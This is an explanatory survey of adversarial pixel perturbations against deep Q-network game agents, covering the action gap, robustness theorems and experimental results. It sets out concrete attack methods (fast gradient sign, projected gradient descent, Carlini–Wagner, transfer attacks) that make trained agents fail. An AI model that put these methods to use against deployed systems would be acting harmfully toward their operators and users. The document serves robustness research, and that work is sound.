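# Adversarial observation perturbations and non-robust features in deep Q-networks

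## How a deep Q-network turns pixels into an action, and what can be perturbed

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that plays a video game by estimating, from the pixels on the screen, how much reward each available action will bring, and then taking the action with the highest estimate. DQNs are a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards rather than by copying labelled examples. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method on seven Atari 2600 games. The network outperformed all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

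Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that deep Q-networks (DQNs) share a known weakness of image classifiers. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels, called adversarial observation perturbations, make a trained DQN pick bad actions, even when the changes are too faint for a person to notice. These perturbations are a security problem, and they also cast doubt on what the network has learned. In Pong, for example, a perturbation can send the paddle the wrong way without moving the ball, even though a high score would seem to require some internal estimate of the ball's position.

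### From pixels to Q-values

The Atari 2600 produces a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels, sixty times a second. Mnih and colleagues convert each picture to greyscale, then shrink and crop it to 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the network receives the last four frames stacked. That makes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, which most implementations scale to between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

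The network that processes these numbers is small by current standards. The version in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has three layers of filters, each of which slides over the image and responds to local patterns. A layer of 512 units then combines the responses, and a final layer outputs one number, the Q-value, for each action. In Pong, for example, there are six actions and so six Q-values. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, called the greedy action, but during training it also makes occasional random moves to explore. Papers use epsilon for both the rate of random moves and the size of a perturbation, which are unrelated. The agent usually decides only on every fourth frame and repeats its action in between, so each decision covers about a fifteenth of a second of play.

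A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward from taking an action now and acting greedily afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, does the shrinking: at the common setting of 0.99, a point that arrives fifty decisions from now counts for about 0.6. Training pushes the Q-value of the action taken towards the Q-learning target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

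where $r$ is the reward that followed the action, $s'$ is the next observation, and $\theta^-$ stands for the weights of an older copy of the network. In words, the target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step. The agent stores its past experience in a memory, and each training step draws a random sample from it and reduces the squared difference between $y$ and the current Q-value. The older copy keeps the target still for a while. Without it, every update to the network would also move the value that the network is supposed to match.

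Two variants of the DQN come up often in work on perturbations. Double DQN selects the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the older copy, because taking the maximum over noisy estimates tends to pick ones that are too high. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dueling DQN, which splits the last layers into two streams. One estimates how good the situation is overall, the other estimates how much better or worse each action is than the average, and the network adds the two to get Q-values. Both variants still take pixels as input, output one Q-value per action, and choose the action with the highest value.

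An image classifier learns from labels that people have attached to pictures, but nobody tells a deep Q-network the correct action. The only outside information in the Q-learning target is the game's reward, and the rest comes from the network's own estimates. Mnih and colleagues also gave the network no game-specific information or hand-designed visual features, so no input is marked "ball" or "paddle". Training gives more weight to any pixel pattern that brings the Q-values closer to their targets, whatever the pattern depicts.

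### The action gap

The action gap is the difference between the Q-value of the greedy action, which is the highest in a given state, and the second-highest Q-value (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*). The term goes back to a 2011 paper by Farahmand.

In Pong, the margin can vary widely within a single rally. The agent controls the right paddle, gains a point when the ball passes the opponent and loses one when the ball passes its own paddle. While the ball is still crossing the screen, a trained DQN gives all actions a value of around 0.7. The agent has plenty of time to get into position, so its choice of action for the next fifteenth of a second hardly matters. When the ball is close and the paddle has to rise to meet it, the value of "up" stays high and the value of "down" falls to about −0.9, because pressing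 "down" now means losing the point. When the agent has returned the ball and is about to score, the values of all actions converge again, near 1.

Other games have the same structure. Wang and colleagues point out that in the racing game Enduro, steering left or right matters only when a collision is imminent. They also measured the action gap for a double DQN trained on the submarine game Seaquest. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, Wang's team found an average Q-value of 15 and an average action gap of 0.04, less than 0.3% of the value. The gap is small because a Q-value adds up the rewards expected from now on, and most of those will come whichever action the agent takes first.

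The gap also depends on the network, so two networks playing the same game can have quite different gaps. Nagarajan and colleagues added a layer to the DQN that represents the Q-values as a shared baseline plus small differences between actions. This widened the gap relative to the average Q-value in a large majority of 57 Atari games, though their aim was faster learning rather than resistance to attack.

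If a perturbation moves each action's Q-value by at most Λ, the greedy action can change only where the gap between the two highest Q-values is at most 2Λ, since at worst the highest falls by Λ and the second-highest rises by Λ. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) gives this bound for errors that arise during training, but it holds whatever the source of the disturbance. In a Seaquest state with the average gap, moving two Q-values of about 15 by 0.02 each in opposite directions could be enough to change the action. Whether a small change to the pixels can move them that far depends on how steeply the network's outputs respond to its inputs.

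The gap is an imperfect measure of danger for two reasons. First, some actions are redundant. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts six actions in Pong, four of which have no effect on the paddle. When standing still is the best move, those four should have almost identical Q-values, so the gap is close to zero even though switching among them does no harm. Second, the gap estimates the loss from a single wrong action, assuming the agent plays greedily from then on. An attacker who interferes with every decision breaks that assumption, and many mistakes that each do little harm can together leave the paddle at the wrong end of the screen when the ball arrives.

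### What an observation perturbation changes

The emulator, the program that imitates the console, keeps an internal state that includes the ball's position and motion, and it draws a picture from that state. A DQN receives only the picture. An observation perturbation changes the pixels the network receives without changing the emulator's state. If the clean input is $x$, the network computes its Q-values from $x + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a list of 28,224 small numbers, one for each value in $x$.

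*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a clear example of an observation perturbation in Pong. The attack finds the ball in each frame by its brightness and shifts those pixels downward without moving the real ball. The DQN positions the paddle for the lower ball, misses the real one and loses the point. Like every observation perturbation, this one affects the game only through the actions it causes the DQN to take.

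Moving the ball inside the emulator, by contrast, would change the game itself. The picture would then be accurate, and if the best action changed, an agent that switched to it would be behaving correctly. The two kinds of intervention are easy to confuse because some modified games seem to change the world but change only the picture. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested agents on two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent's paddle is invisible but plays as usual, so only the observation differs. In the other, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, which changes how the game unfolds.

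The studies limit the size of the perturbation using a parameter epsilon, because an attacker who could change the pixels without limit could show the network a different game. Huang and colleagues measure that size in three ways. To make the three comparable, they set each cap at the size of a perturbation that changes every input by epsilon. The right-hand column below lists the resulting caps for a DQN's 28,224 inputs and an epsilon of 0.001.

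| Measure | What it limits | Cap for epsilon = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single-pixel change (ℓ∞ norm) | How far any one input may move | 0.001 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) | The square root of the summed squares of all changes | 0.168 |
| Summed change (ℓ1 norm) | The total of all changes, ignoring sign | 28.2 |

Ordinary image files store each grey value in one of 256 steps, and on a scale from 0 to 1 a step is about 0.004. A change of 0.001 per pixel is a quarter of a step, so rounding removes it when the picture is saved in this format. Huang and colleagues give a Pong example in which a perturbation makes the DQN miss the ball, even though the perturbed input becomes identical to the original when converted to 8-bit values. An attacker would have to change the numbers that enter the network, because editing only the stored image could not produce such a small perturbation.

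The cap on the summed change instead lets the attacker change a few pixels by a large amount. A budget of 28.2 is enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 inputs from black to white and leave the rest alone. In a second Pong example from Huang and colleagues, the best use of such a budget was to draw a "fake" ball below the real one, which a person would easily see. A small perturbation is therefore not always invisible, and attacks that succeed under different measures may have little in common. Under each measure, the attacker typically finds the perturbation by calculating which pixel changes most reduce the greedy action's value relative to the other actions.

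### Three kinds of input in Pong

The fake ball and the invisible change both make the agent miss, but they suggest different things about the network. To describe the difference, we need a way to classify what is on the screen.

A causal game variable is a quantity in the game's real state that affects what happens next or what reward follows. The ball's position is one, because moving the ball inside the emulator and leaving everything else alone would change the rest of the rally. The ball's speed and direction and the height of the agent's own paddle are also causal variables. A network that relied on the ball's position could still fall for a fake ball, much as a person could, because the picture would contain false information about a causal variable.

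Other things on the screen merely move with the ball, and the opponent's paddle is the best-documented case. Delfosse and colleagues built an agent that receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels and chooses its moves with a human-readable decision tree. In Pong, the agent chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. It did so because the computer opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, which keeps the correlation between the opponent's paddle height and the ball's height above 99%. The researchers suggest that the paddle is also a more dependable signal because the ball flickers on screen.

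Agents that learn from pixels may have picked up the same shortcut. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle, the scores of their pixel-based agents fell to the level of random play. Most of these agents used Proximal Policy Optimization, a method that learns action probabilities directly instead of Q-values, but the researchers report similar drops for DQN agents. This does not quite prove that the agents relied on the paddle, since they had also never encountered a Pong screen with a paddle missing in training. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) offers weaker evidence. Agents facing an opponent that always tracked the ball frequently reached the winning score of 21 after about 6,000 training iterations, while the baseline agent facing an opponent that tracked it only half the time could not get above 15 in 10,000 iterations. The agents'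 use of the paddle as a second indicator of the ball's position would explain this, but so might other differences between the two opponents.

The height of the opponent's paddle helps determine whether the opponent returns the next shot, so an agent could reasonably aim away from it. But the paddle is only a correlated input when the network uses it as a proxy for the ball. Because the same object can be causal for one purpose and a proxy for another, it is risky to judge a network by which objects its Q-values respond to.

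Lastly, some pixel patterns have no meaning in the game, such as a faint speckle across the black background that corresponds to no object and that no player would miss if it were removed. Huang and colleagues' invisible perturbation looks like this to a human observer, and it is not obvious why a Q-value should respond to it.

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial perturbations fool image classifiers because the training data contain non-robust features. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, summarises these as features that are useful for classifying the data but extremely sensitive to small perturbations, and so incomprehensible to people. A feature here is any number computed from the image. In a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on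 average over ordinary images, meaning that its sign tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if that average falls below zero once an adversary may alter each image within the size limit. Non-robust features are still real regularities in the data, and Korkmaz notes that training only for accuracy does nothing to discourage a model from using them.

A DQN has no labels, so the natural equivalent of a "useful" feature is one that helps predict the Q-learning target on the kind of frames the agent meets in training. Whether a feature is fragile and whether it plays a causal role are separate questions. The opponent's paddle, for example, is a proxy for the ball, but it is large and bright, so an attacker can't hide it without a visible change. A faint pattern might be predictive if the way the game draws its frames leaves a trace that correlates with reward. It might also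 predict nothing, in which case the network's response to it is an error in approximating the Q-values.

When a tiny perturbation changes which action has the highest Q-value, the change alone does not show what the Q-value depended on. It may have depended on the ball, with the perturbation disturbing the network's estimate of where the ball was. It may instead have depended on something that usually accompanies the ball, or on a pattern that no player would recognise as part of the game.

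## What theory says about when a small change flips the best action

The action gap measures how far the Q-values have to move to change the best action. How far a given perturbation moves them depends on the network, and deep networks are hard to analyse. The effect can be calculated exactly for a simpler model in which each Q-value is a weighted sum of the pixels, and this calculation shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a wrong action.

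### The worst perturbation of a linear Q-function

Suppose that $Q(x, a) = w_a \cdot x$, where $x$ is the list of inputs and $w_a$ is a list of weights for action $a$, one per input. Let $a$ be the greedy action and $b$ a rival, and write $d = w_a - w_b$ for the difference between their weights. The gap between the two actions is $d \cdot x$, and a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by

$$d \cdot \eta = \sum_i d_i \eta_i$$

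If no input may change by more than $\epsilon$, each term in the sum is lowest when $\eta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the opposite sign to $d_i$. The worst perturbation is therefore $\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w_b - w_a)$, which lowers the gap by $\epsilon \sum_i |d_i|$. The greedy action stays the same under every perturbation within this limit if its lead over each other action is larger than the reduction for that pair.

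A DQN has 28,224 inputs. If the mean absolute weight difference is 0.02 (illustrative, not measured) and epsilon is 0.001, each input lowers the action gap by 0.00002 on average, and together they lower it by about 0.56. The average action gap in Seaquest was 0.04, about one-fourteenth of that.

A perturbation of the same size with random signs has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. The sum of $n$ random signs is typically around $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, so the gap moves by about 0.001 × 0.02 × 168, or 0.003. The worst-case perturbation moves the gap 168 times as far, where 168 is the square root of the input dimension. This ratio assumes that all the weight differences have the same magnitude. If they follow a normal distribution, it falls to about 134, which makes little practical difference.

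The attacker keeps this advantage under other measures of perturbation size. Under a cap on Euclidean length, the best perturbation is proportional to $-d$. Under a cap on the summed change, the attacker puts all of the change into the few inputs with the largest weight differences. With the comparable caps that Huang and colleagues used (0.168 for Euclidean length and 28.2 for summed change), each attack also lowers the gap by at least 0.56, as long as the pixels have room to move.

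Over a small enough region of inputs, a DQN is approximately linear, and the gradient of the gap, meaning its rate of change with respect to each input, takes the place of $d$. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues developed for image classifiers, applies the sign rule to a gradient of this kind. In the linear model $d$ is the same in every frame, so one perturbation works wherever $a$ is the greedy action and $b$ the rival. In a deep network the gradient changes from frame to frame, by an amount that has to be measured, so the same perturbation may not work in all of them.

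### One direction that lowers the score in many states

A changed action is not always a worse one, so Korkmaz (2022) defines a high-sensitivity direction by its effect on expected total reward. A direction qualifies if adding a small multiple of it to every observation sharply lowers that reward, while adding a random perturbation of the same length leaves it about the same.

She then proves that such directions exist for a linear policy that takes the action with the highest $w_a \cdot s$ in state $s$. The proof needs four assumptions:

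- The weight vectors of different actions are not too similar: the product $w_a \cdot w_{a'}$ is less than a fraction α of the smaller squared length, with α below 1.
- No weight vector is more than a constant factor β longer than another.
- In some set of states that provides a large share of the total reward, the best action earns 1, and one particular action $b$ earns 0 in many of them.
- In those states, the best action leads every other action by at least $c$ and at most $D$, both positive constants.

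Under these assumptions, the weight vector of the bad action, $w_b$, is a high-sensitivity direction. Adding $\epsilon w_b$ to the observation raises the value of $b$ relative to any other action by at least $\epsilon(1-\alpha)\|w_b\|^2$. Korkmaz sets $\epsilon$ so that this minimum equals $2D$, twice the largest lead, and the agent then takes action $b$ in every state of the set. A random vector of the same length is almost at right angles to every weight vector when the number of inputs $n$ is large. Its effect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the best action keeps its lead.

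The perturbation in this proof has Euclidean length $2D / ((1-\alpha)\|w_b\|)$, which is small only if the weights are large compared with the gaps. In Pong, "up" leads "down" by roughly 1.6 when the ball is close. If that is the largest lead, each weight has magnitude 0.02, and α is close to zero, the perturbation changes each pixel by about 0.006, or one and a half grey steps, which a person would hardly notice.

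Some games don't meet the assumptions as stated. Pong's redundant actions should have nearly identical weight vectors, but treating duplicates as one action fixes this. Q-values can also share a large common part, as in Seaquest, which makes the weight vectors similar. Subtracting the same vector from every weight vector doesn't change the greedy action in any state, so the condition only has to hold after the common part is removed.

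### Playing with a falsified observation

Korkmaz's proposition takes the policy as given. Whether a better policy could withstand the attack depends on the game as well as the network. To study this question, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) define a state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. This model adds an adversary to a Markov decision process, the standard description of a game as states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The adversary replaces the true state $s$ with an observation from a permitted set $B(s)$, for example all images within epsilon of the true one. The agent chooses its action from the false observation, and the game continues from the true state.

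In a partially observable process, the agent also fails to see the true state, but its observation is drawn at random with fixed probabilities rather than chosen by an adversary to do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state and does not change over time, which fits attacks on a network whose weights no longer change.

Zhang and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, a repeated update similar to the one that computes ordinary values converges to the policy's value under the strongest attack. An optimal robust policy must do at least as well as every other policy in every state when each faces its own strongest adversary, but such a policy does not always exist.

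A game with two states and one move shows why. When the ball is high, only "up" earns a point, and when it is low, only "down" does. The adversary can show the agent either state in place of the other. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent presses "up" after seeing a high ball, and $q$ the probability after seeing a low one. The adversary shows whichever state makes the correct action less likely, so on average the agent earns the smaller of $p$ and $q$ when the ball is high, and 1 minus the larger when it is low.

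Under attack, the normal best policy, $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, earns nothing in either state. Tossing a coin earns 0.5 in both, and no deterministic policy earns that much in both. Always pressing "up" earns 1 when the ball is high and 0 when it is low, and always pressing "down" does the reverse. No policy earns 1 in both states, so none is best everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also prove that random policies can be better and that an optimal policy may not exist, using a three-state example in which the normal best policy again earns nothing under attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that the 2020 paper gave no explicit algorithm for solving the process.

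Zhang and colleagues also show that the value a policy loses under the strongest attack is at most a constant times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to its action probabilities. The constant is $2[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward, or about 19,800 at a discount factor of 0.99 with rewards between −1 and 1. Values in such a game lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the value by more than 200. A DQN that always plays greedily either keeps its action or switches completely, so the change in its action probabilities is 0 or 1. The bound is therefore informative for a DQN only if no perturbation changes the greedy action in any state, in which case the loss is zero.

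### When the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

The two-state game has no optimal robust policy because the adversary can disguise a state as one with a different best action. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rule this out by assuming consistency, meaning that any two states within epsilon of each other have the same best action according to the true optimal Q-values, $Q^*$. They prove that under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy.

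If the adversary shows $s'$ instead of $s$, the optimal policy takes the best action for $s'$, which is also the best action for $s$, so it loses no reward. No other policy can do better under attack, since none does better even without one. Robustness therefore doesn't reduce reward if the agent has the true Q-values, or at least ranks the best action first at every observation the adversary can produce.

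The assumption that changes smaller than epsilon preserve the best action is strong, because it requires states with different best actions to lie further apart than epsilon. If an agent could get from any state to any other in steps shorter than epsilon, one action would be best in the whole game. Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare. They prove that every exception lies within epsilon of a tie between best actions or of a jump in the true values, and estimate the share of such states at around $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the state space. This share would be extremely small for images.

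However, their proof of that figure covers only continuous values and finitely many tied states. Where the best action changes, ties normally form a whole surface, and a layer of thickness epsilon around a surface shrinks in proportion to epsilon. Harmless ties, such as those between Pong's redundant actions, are also common in some games, so the theorem gives little information about how rare the harmful exceptions are.

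*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption about the game and instead allows the adversary to show only states that share the true state's best action. It reaches the same conclusion, and the same gap remains between its model and an adversary limited only by perturbation size.

For faint perturbations of Atari frames, the assumption is still plausible. Moving the ball by one pixel changes some inputs by much more than one grey step (about 0.004), so a perturbation of that size is unlikely to turn one real frame into another. The game usually never draws the perturbed picture, so its rules don't define a value for it. The natural choice is to give it the values of the frame it came from. The assumption then holds unless the same perturbed picture could have come from two frames with different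 best actions.

### Average error and worst-case error

Trained DQNs are not robust, even if the optimal policy that deep Q-learning aims for is. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. Training reduces the Bellman error, the difference between each Q-value and its Q-learning target, on average over the states the DQN visits. This average can be tiny while the error in a few states is large.

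They construct a decision process in which a Q-function can have an arbitrarily small average error and pick a wrong action in only a tiny share of states, yet almost every state lies within epsilon of one of those states. For example, suppose the states form a line of length 1 and epsilon is 0.01. A Q-function that is wrong on 50 evenly spaced slivers, each a millionth wide, is wrong on 0.005% of the line, but every point lies within 0.01 of a sliver. The result also covers the squared error that Mnih and colleagues used.

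Limiting the largest error rules out the slivers, because errors of at most δ can change the greedy action only where the true gap is at most 2δ. Li and colleagues show that, in the same decision process, the share of attackable states then falls to about 2 epsilon plus a term proportional to δ. They also show that a small worst-case Bellman error guarantees Q-values close to the true ones everywhere, because the largest distance from the true values is at most the largest Bellman error divided by $1 - \gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 100 times the largest Bellman error, so guaranteeing Q-values within 0.02, half the average gap in Seaquest, requires a worst-case Bellman error of at most 0.0002.

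These theorems prove that a function can have a small average error and still be extremely fragile, but not that training finds such functions. The version for practical Q-learning also requires the agent to visit every state and action with some minimum probability. Li and colleagues justify this requirement by the random moves the agent makes during training, but those moves reach unusual game positions and never produce a perturbed frame.

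Their experiments suggest that most of the protection comes from training on the neighbourhood of each frame, and that giving more weight to the frames with the largest errors adds a smaller gain. On RoadRunner, an agent that they trained on the average absolute error scored about 43,800 without an attack and 0 under an attack with an epsilon of 1/255. Their robust agent scored about 49,500 without an attack and 48,200 under the same attack. They trained it on the largest error over all permitted perturbations of each frame, and gave more weight to the frames where this error was largest. When they weighted all frames equally but kept the perturbations, the agent still scored about 36,800 under attack.

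### A linear function that cannot be both accurate and robust

Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. She proves (Theorem 3.3) that for any epsilon there is a decision process in which no linear Q-function can both match the true values and be epsilon-invariant, meaning that no perturbation within epsilon changes the greedy action.

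The construction has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, at distance 1 from each other, and two actions. With epsilon at 0.05, the true values are:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.005 | 0 | Action 1 |
| $s_2$ | 0.8 | 1.0 | Action 2 |

These four numbers determine the values of any linear function that matches them along the line between the two states. At a fraction ξ of the way from $s_1$ to $s_2$, the value of action 1 is $0.005 + 0.795\,\xi$ and the value of action 2 is $\xi$. The two values are equal at $\xi = 0.005/0.205$, or about 0.024. Beyond that point action 2 has the higher value, so a perturbation of less than half the permitted size changes the greedy action at $s_1$.

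Korkmaz then gives a robust linear function that raises the values at $s_1$ to 0.8 and 0.7, which moves the crossing to a third of the way along the line. Action 1 is still the greedy action at $s_1$, but its value is now 160 times too high. She concludes that accuracy and robustness trade off.

The trade-off is real in this example, but its size depends on the function she chose. Pushing the crossing past 0.05 requires the gap at $s_1$ to grow from 0.005 to slightly more than 0.0105. Lowering the value of action 2 there from 0 to −0.006 would be enough along this line, without any overestimate. The theorem shows that some robust linear function greatly overestimates the values, which is weaker than showing that robustness requires it. Her paper then analyses how particular robust training methods affect the Q-values.

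### Whether the two results conflict

Korkmaz's two-state example satisfies the consistency assumption of Li and colleagues because its only states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are more than 0.05 apart. The perturbed observation that flips the linear function's best action is a point between them that the game never produces. A function that is constant within a short distance of each state and changes only between them could match the true values at both and be epsilon-invariant. It would not be linear, but a network with enough units could represent it.

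The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Li and colleagues assume the exact optimal Q-values at every observation the adversary can show. Korkmaz assumes exact values only at the real states and a linear rule everywhere else. She introduces her theorem with the claim that the optimal Q-function is not epsilon-invariant, but the proof covers only linear functions that agree with it at the real states.

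They also differ on what the agent loses by being robust. For Li and colleagues, robustness has no downside because the agent loses no reward. Korkmaz's robust function loses no reward either, since it ranks the best action first in both states, but its values are less accurate. Korkmaz's *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* presents the result of Li and colleagues as a proof that holds under their assumptions, and criticizes the Q-values that their training method produces.

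### True values or their approximation

Some fragility comes from the game itself rather than from the neural network. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* with a traveller who must cross a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is better in fog. Even perfect knowledge of the clear-weather values would not help in fog, because two positions on the narrow bridge that look alike require different steps. The consistency assumption fails there, as it does in the two-state game.

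A perturbation that draws a fake ball in Pong can create the same kind of ambiguity. A change of a quarter of a grey step, however, leaves the real ball clearly visible, and a player with accurate values for the clean frame would have no reason to act differently. If such a small change flips the action, the cause must be the approximation, in the values the network assigns to images it was never trained on.

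The linear model shows one way this can happen. Suppose 10,000 of the inputs are 0 (black) in every training frame. Their weights don't affect any Q-value during training and are never updated, so they keep their random initial values. If the weights for two actions differ by an average of 0.02 in magnitude on those inputs, a perturbation of 0.001 on them alone can shift the gap between the actions' Q-values by 0.2. The Q-values could be exactly right on every real frame and the agent would still be easy to fool. A DQN is more constrained because its filters apply the same weights to busy and empty regions of the image, but the Q-learning target does not penalise a steep response to patterns that never occur in play.

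The true values still matter because they determine how much approximation error the agent can tolerate. If the true gap at $s_1$ in Korkmaz's example were 0.1 instead of 0.005, a linear function could match all the values, and the crossing would lie a third of the way to $s_2$, far outside the permitted perturbation. In games with gaps as small as Seaquest's, even a fairly accurate network has little room for error.

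## Experiments that perturb every frame

A small perturbation can, in theory, flip a DQN's greedy action, and experiments test how easily this happens in trained networks. Researchers compute a new perturbation for every frame, let the agent play on the altered frames, and compare its score with its score on unaltered frames. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how its outputs respond to each pixel, while a black-box attacker doesn't have the weights.

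### Computing a perturbation

An attacker needs a quantity that measures how firmly the network prefers its greedy action, and the gradient of that quantity with respect to the pixels. The greedy action itself won't do. It stays the same under almost every tiny change and then jumps where two Q-values cross, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues solve this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities:

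$$p_a = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}}$$

These probabilities change smoothly with the pixels. The attacker uses them only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still plays greedily. The attacker then tries to raise the cost $J = -\log p_{a^*}$, where $a^*$ is the greedy action. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{b \neq a^*} p_b \left( \nabla_x Q(x,b) - \nabla_x Q(x,a^*) \right)$$

Each term is the direction that most raises one rival action's Q-value relative to the greedy action's, and rivals with higher Q-values get more weight. The fast gradient sign method changes every input by epsilon in the direction that raises the cost, so $\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. With two actions, this is the worst perturbation of the linear model. With more actions, it combines the directions for all the rivals and may not be the best way to promote any one of them.

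The method needs only one gradient calculation per frame, but it assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole step. Projected gradient descent, the iterated form, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. If the perturbation exceeds the size limit, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) uses ten such steps.

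Both methods fix the size of the perturbation and do as much damage as they can. Carlini and Wagner proposed the reverse for image classifiers in 2016: find the smallest perturbation that changes the output. For a DQN, the attacker minimises

$$\|\eta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left( Q(x+\eta, a^*) - \max_{b \neq a^*} Q(x+\eta, b), \; -\kappa \right)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second decreases as the Q-value of the original greedy action falls relative to the others, and stops decreasing once another action's Q-value is higher by the margin κ. The attacker searches for the smallest constant $c$ at which the attack still works. This method needs no softmax because the difference between two Q-values has a useful gradient.

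In the linear model, the shortest perturbation that closes a gap has a Euclidean length equal to the gap divided by the length of the weight difference $d$. With the illustrative weight difference of 0.02 per input and Seaquest's average gap of 0.04, that length is about 0.012. Each input then typically changes by 0.00007, or about 1/55 of a grey step.

The Carlini–Wagner perturbation usually spreads over most of the image, because many small changes have a smaller squared length than a few large ones. The elastic-net version adds a penalty of β times the sum of the absolute changes. At each step, any input that would move by less than β is reset to its original value. The resulting perturbation changes fewer pixels by larger amounts.

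### The first scores under attack

In 2017, Huang and colleagues tested the fast gradient method on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN and with two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). All agents used the same network design, so differences between them come from the training.

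Huang et al. (2017) trained five networks for each game and algorithm, each from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best, though some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, left only one. Each reported score is an average over ten runs of the game.

DQN, TRPO and A3C all produced fragile agents in all four games. In many cases, a perturbation that changed no pixel by more than 0.001 cut the score by half or more. The DQNs were the most fragile, especially under this kind of limit in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. One possible reason is that TRPO and A3C agents sample their actions from learned probabilities. A small shift in those probabilities makes them miss an occasional good move, while a DQN switches completely as soon as another action's Q-value is higher. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the ranking of the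 algorithms is only suggestive because it is based on ten rollouts of at most three networks.

Rounding to 8-bit frames removes a change of 0.001, so the result is weak evidence that the attack is practical. An attacker who could alter the numbers after the software converts the frame could probably change the agent's actions directly.

The result still shows that the network's Q-values change so steeply that the greedy action can flip between two neighbouring grey levels. Where the software stores frames in 8 bits, as is usual, inputs between grey levels never occur in play or training, so training constrains the network's output there only through its behaviour at the grey levels on either side. But the fragility extends to perturbations that survive rounding. A perturbation of 1/255, exactly one grey step, was enough to reduce the score of Li and colleagues' ordinary RoadRunner agent to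 0.

### The fake ball and the invisible change

At the same epsilon, attacks that capped the summed change reduced performance the most in Huang and colleagues' experiments. One such attack produced the fake ball in Pong, although it was not programmed to draw a ball. It changed the pixels to which the cost function was most sensitive, and those pixels formed a ball below the real one. After the frames are shrunk, a Pong ball covers only about two pixels in each, so the budget of 28 inputs was more than enough to draw one.

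The example suggests that, at least in this frame, the Q-values depended on something close to the ball's position, which is a causal game variable. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a network that reacted to any bright spot in the paddle's path would have made the same mistake.

The invisible perturbation, which changed the same DQN's action in Pong, used the same cost function and differed only in its cap. In the linear model, a cap on the largest change lets the attacker use all 28,224 weight differences, while a cap on the summed change leaves only the largest. A network can therefore respond strongly to the ball and weakly to almost everything else, and the weak responses can add up to more than the strong one. This means the success of the invisible attack doesn't prove that the network ignores the ball. For the same reason, a network whose action changes when a fake ball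 is added may still have other weaknesses unrelated to the ball.

The sparse attack also differs in practice, because a change from black to white survives any rounding.

### Attacking a network through another network

An attacker who can't see the target's weights can train another network on the same game, compute perturbations on that network and apply them to the target. Huang and colleagues tested two versions of this attack. In the first, the attacker knows the learning algorithm and network design but not the random starting weights. In the second, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm either, so perturbations computed on an A3C network might be applied to a DQN. They tested every pairing of the agents they had kept.

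The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the target network. Perturbations computed on the target itself did the most damage, followed by those from another network trained with the same algorithm, then those from a network trained with a different algorithm. Even the last kind lowered the score considerably in most games, particularly at larger values of epsilon.

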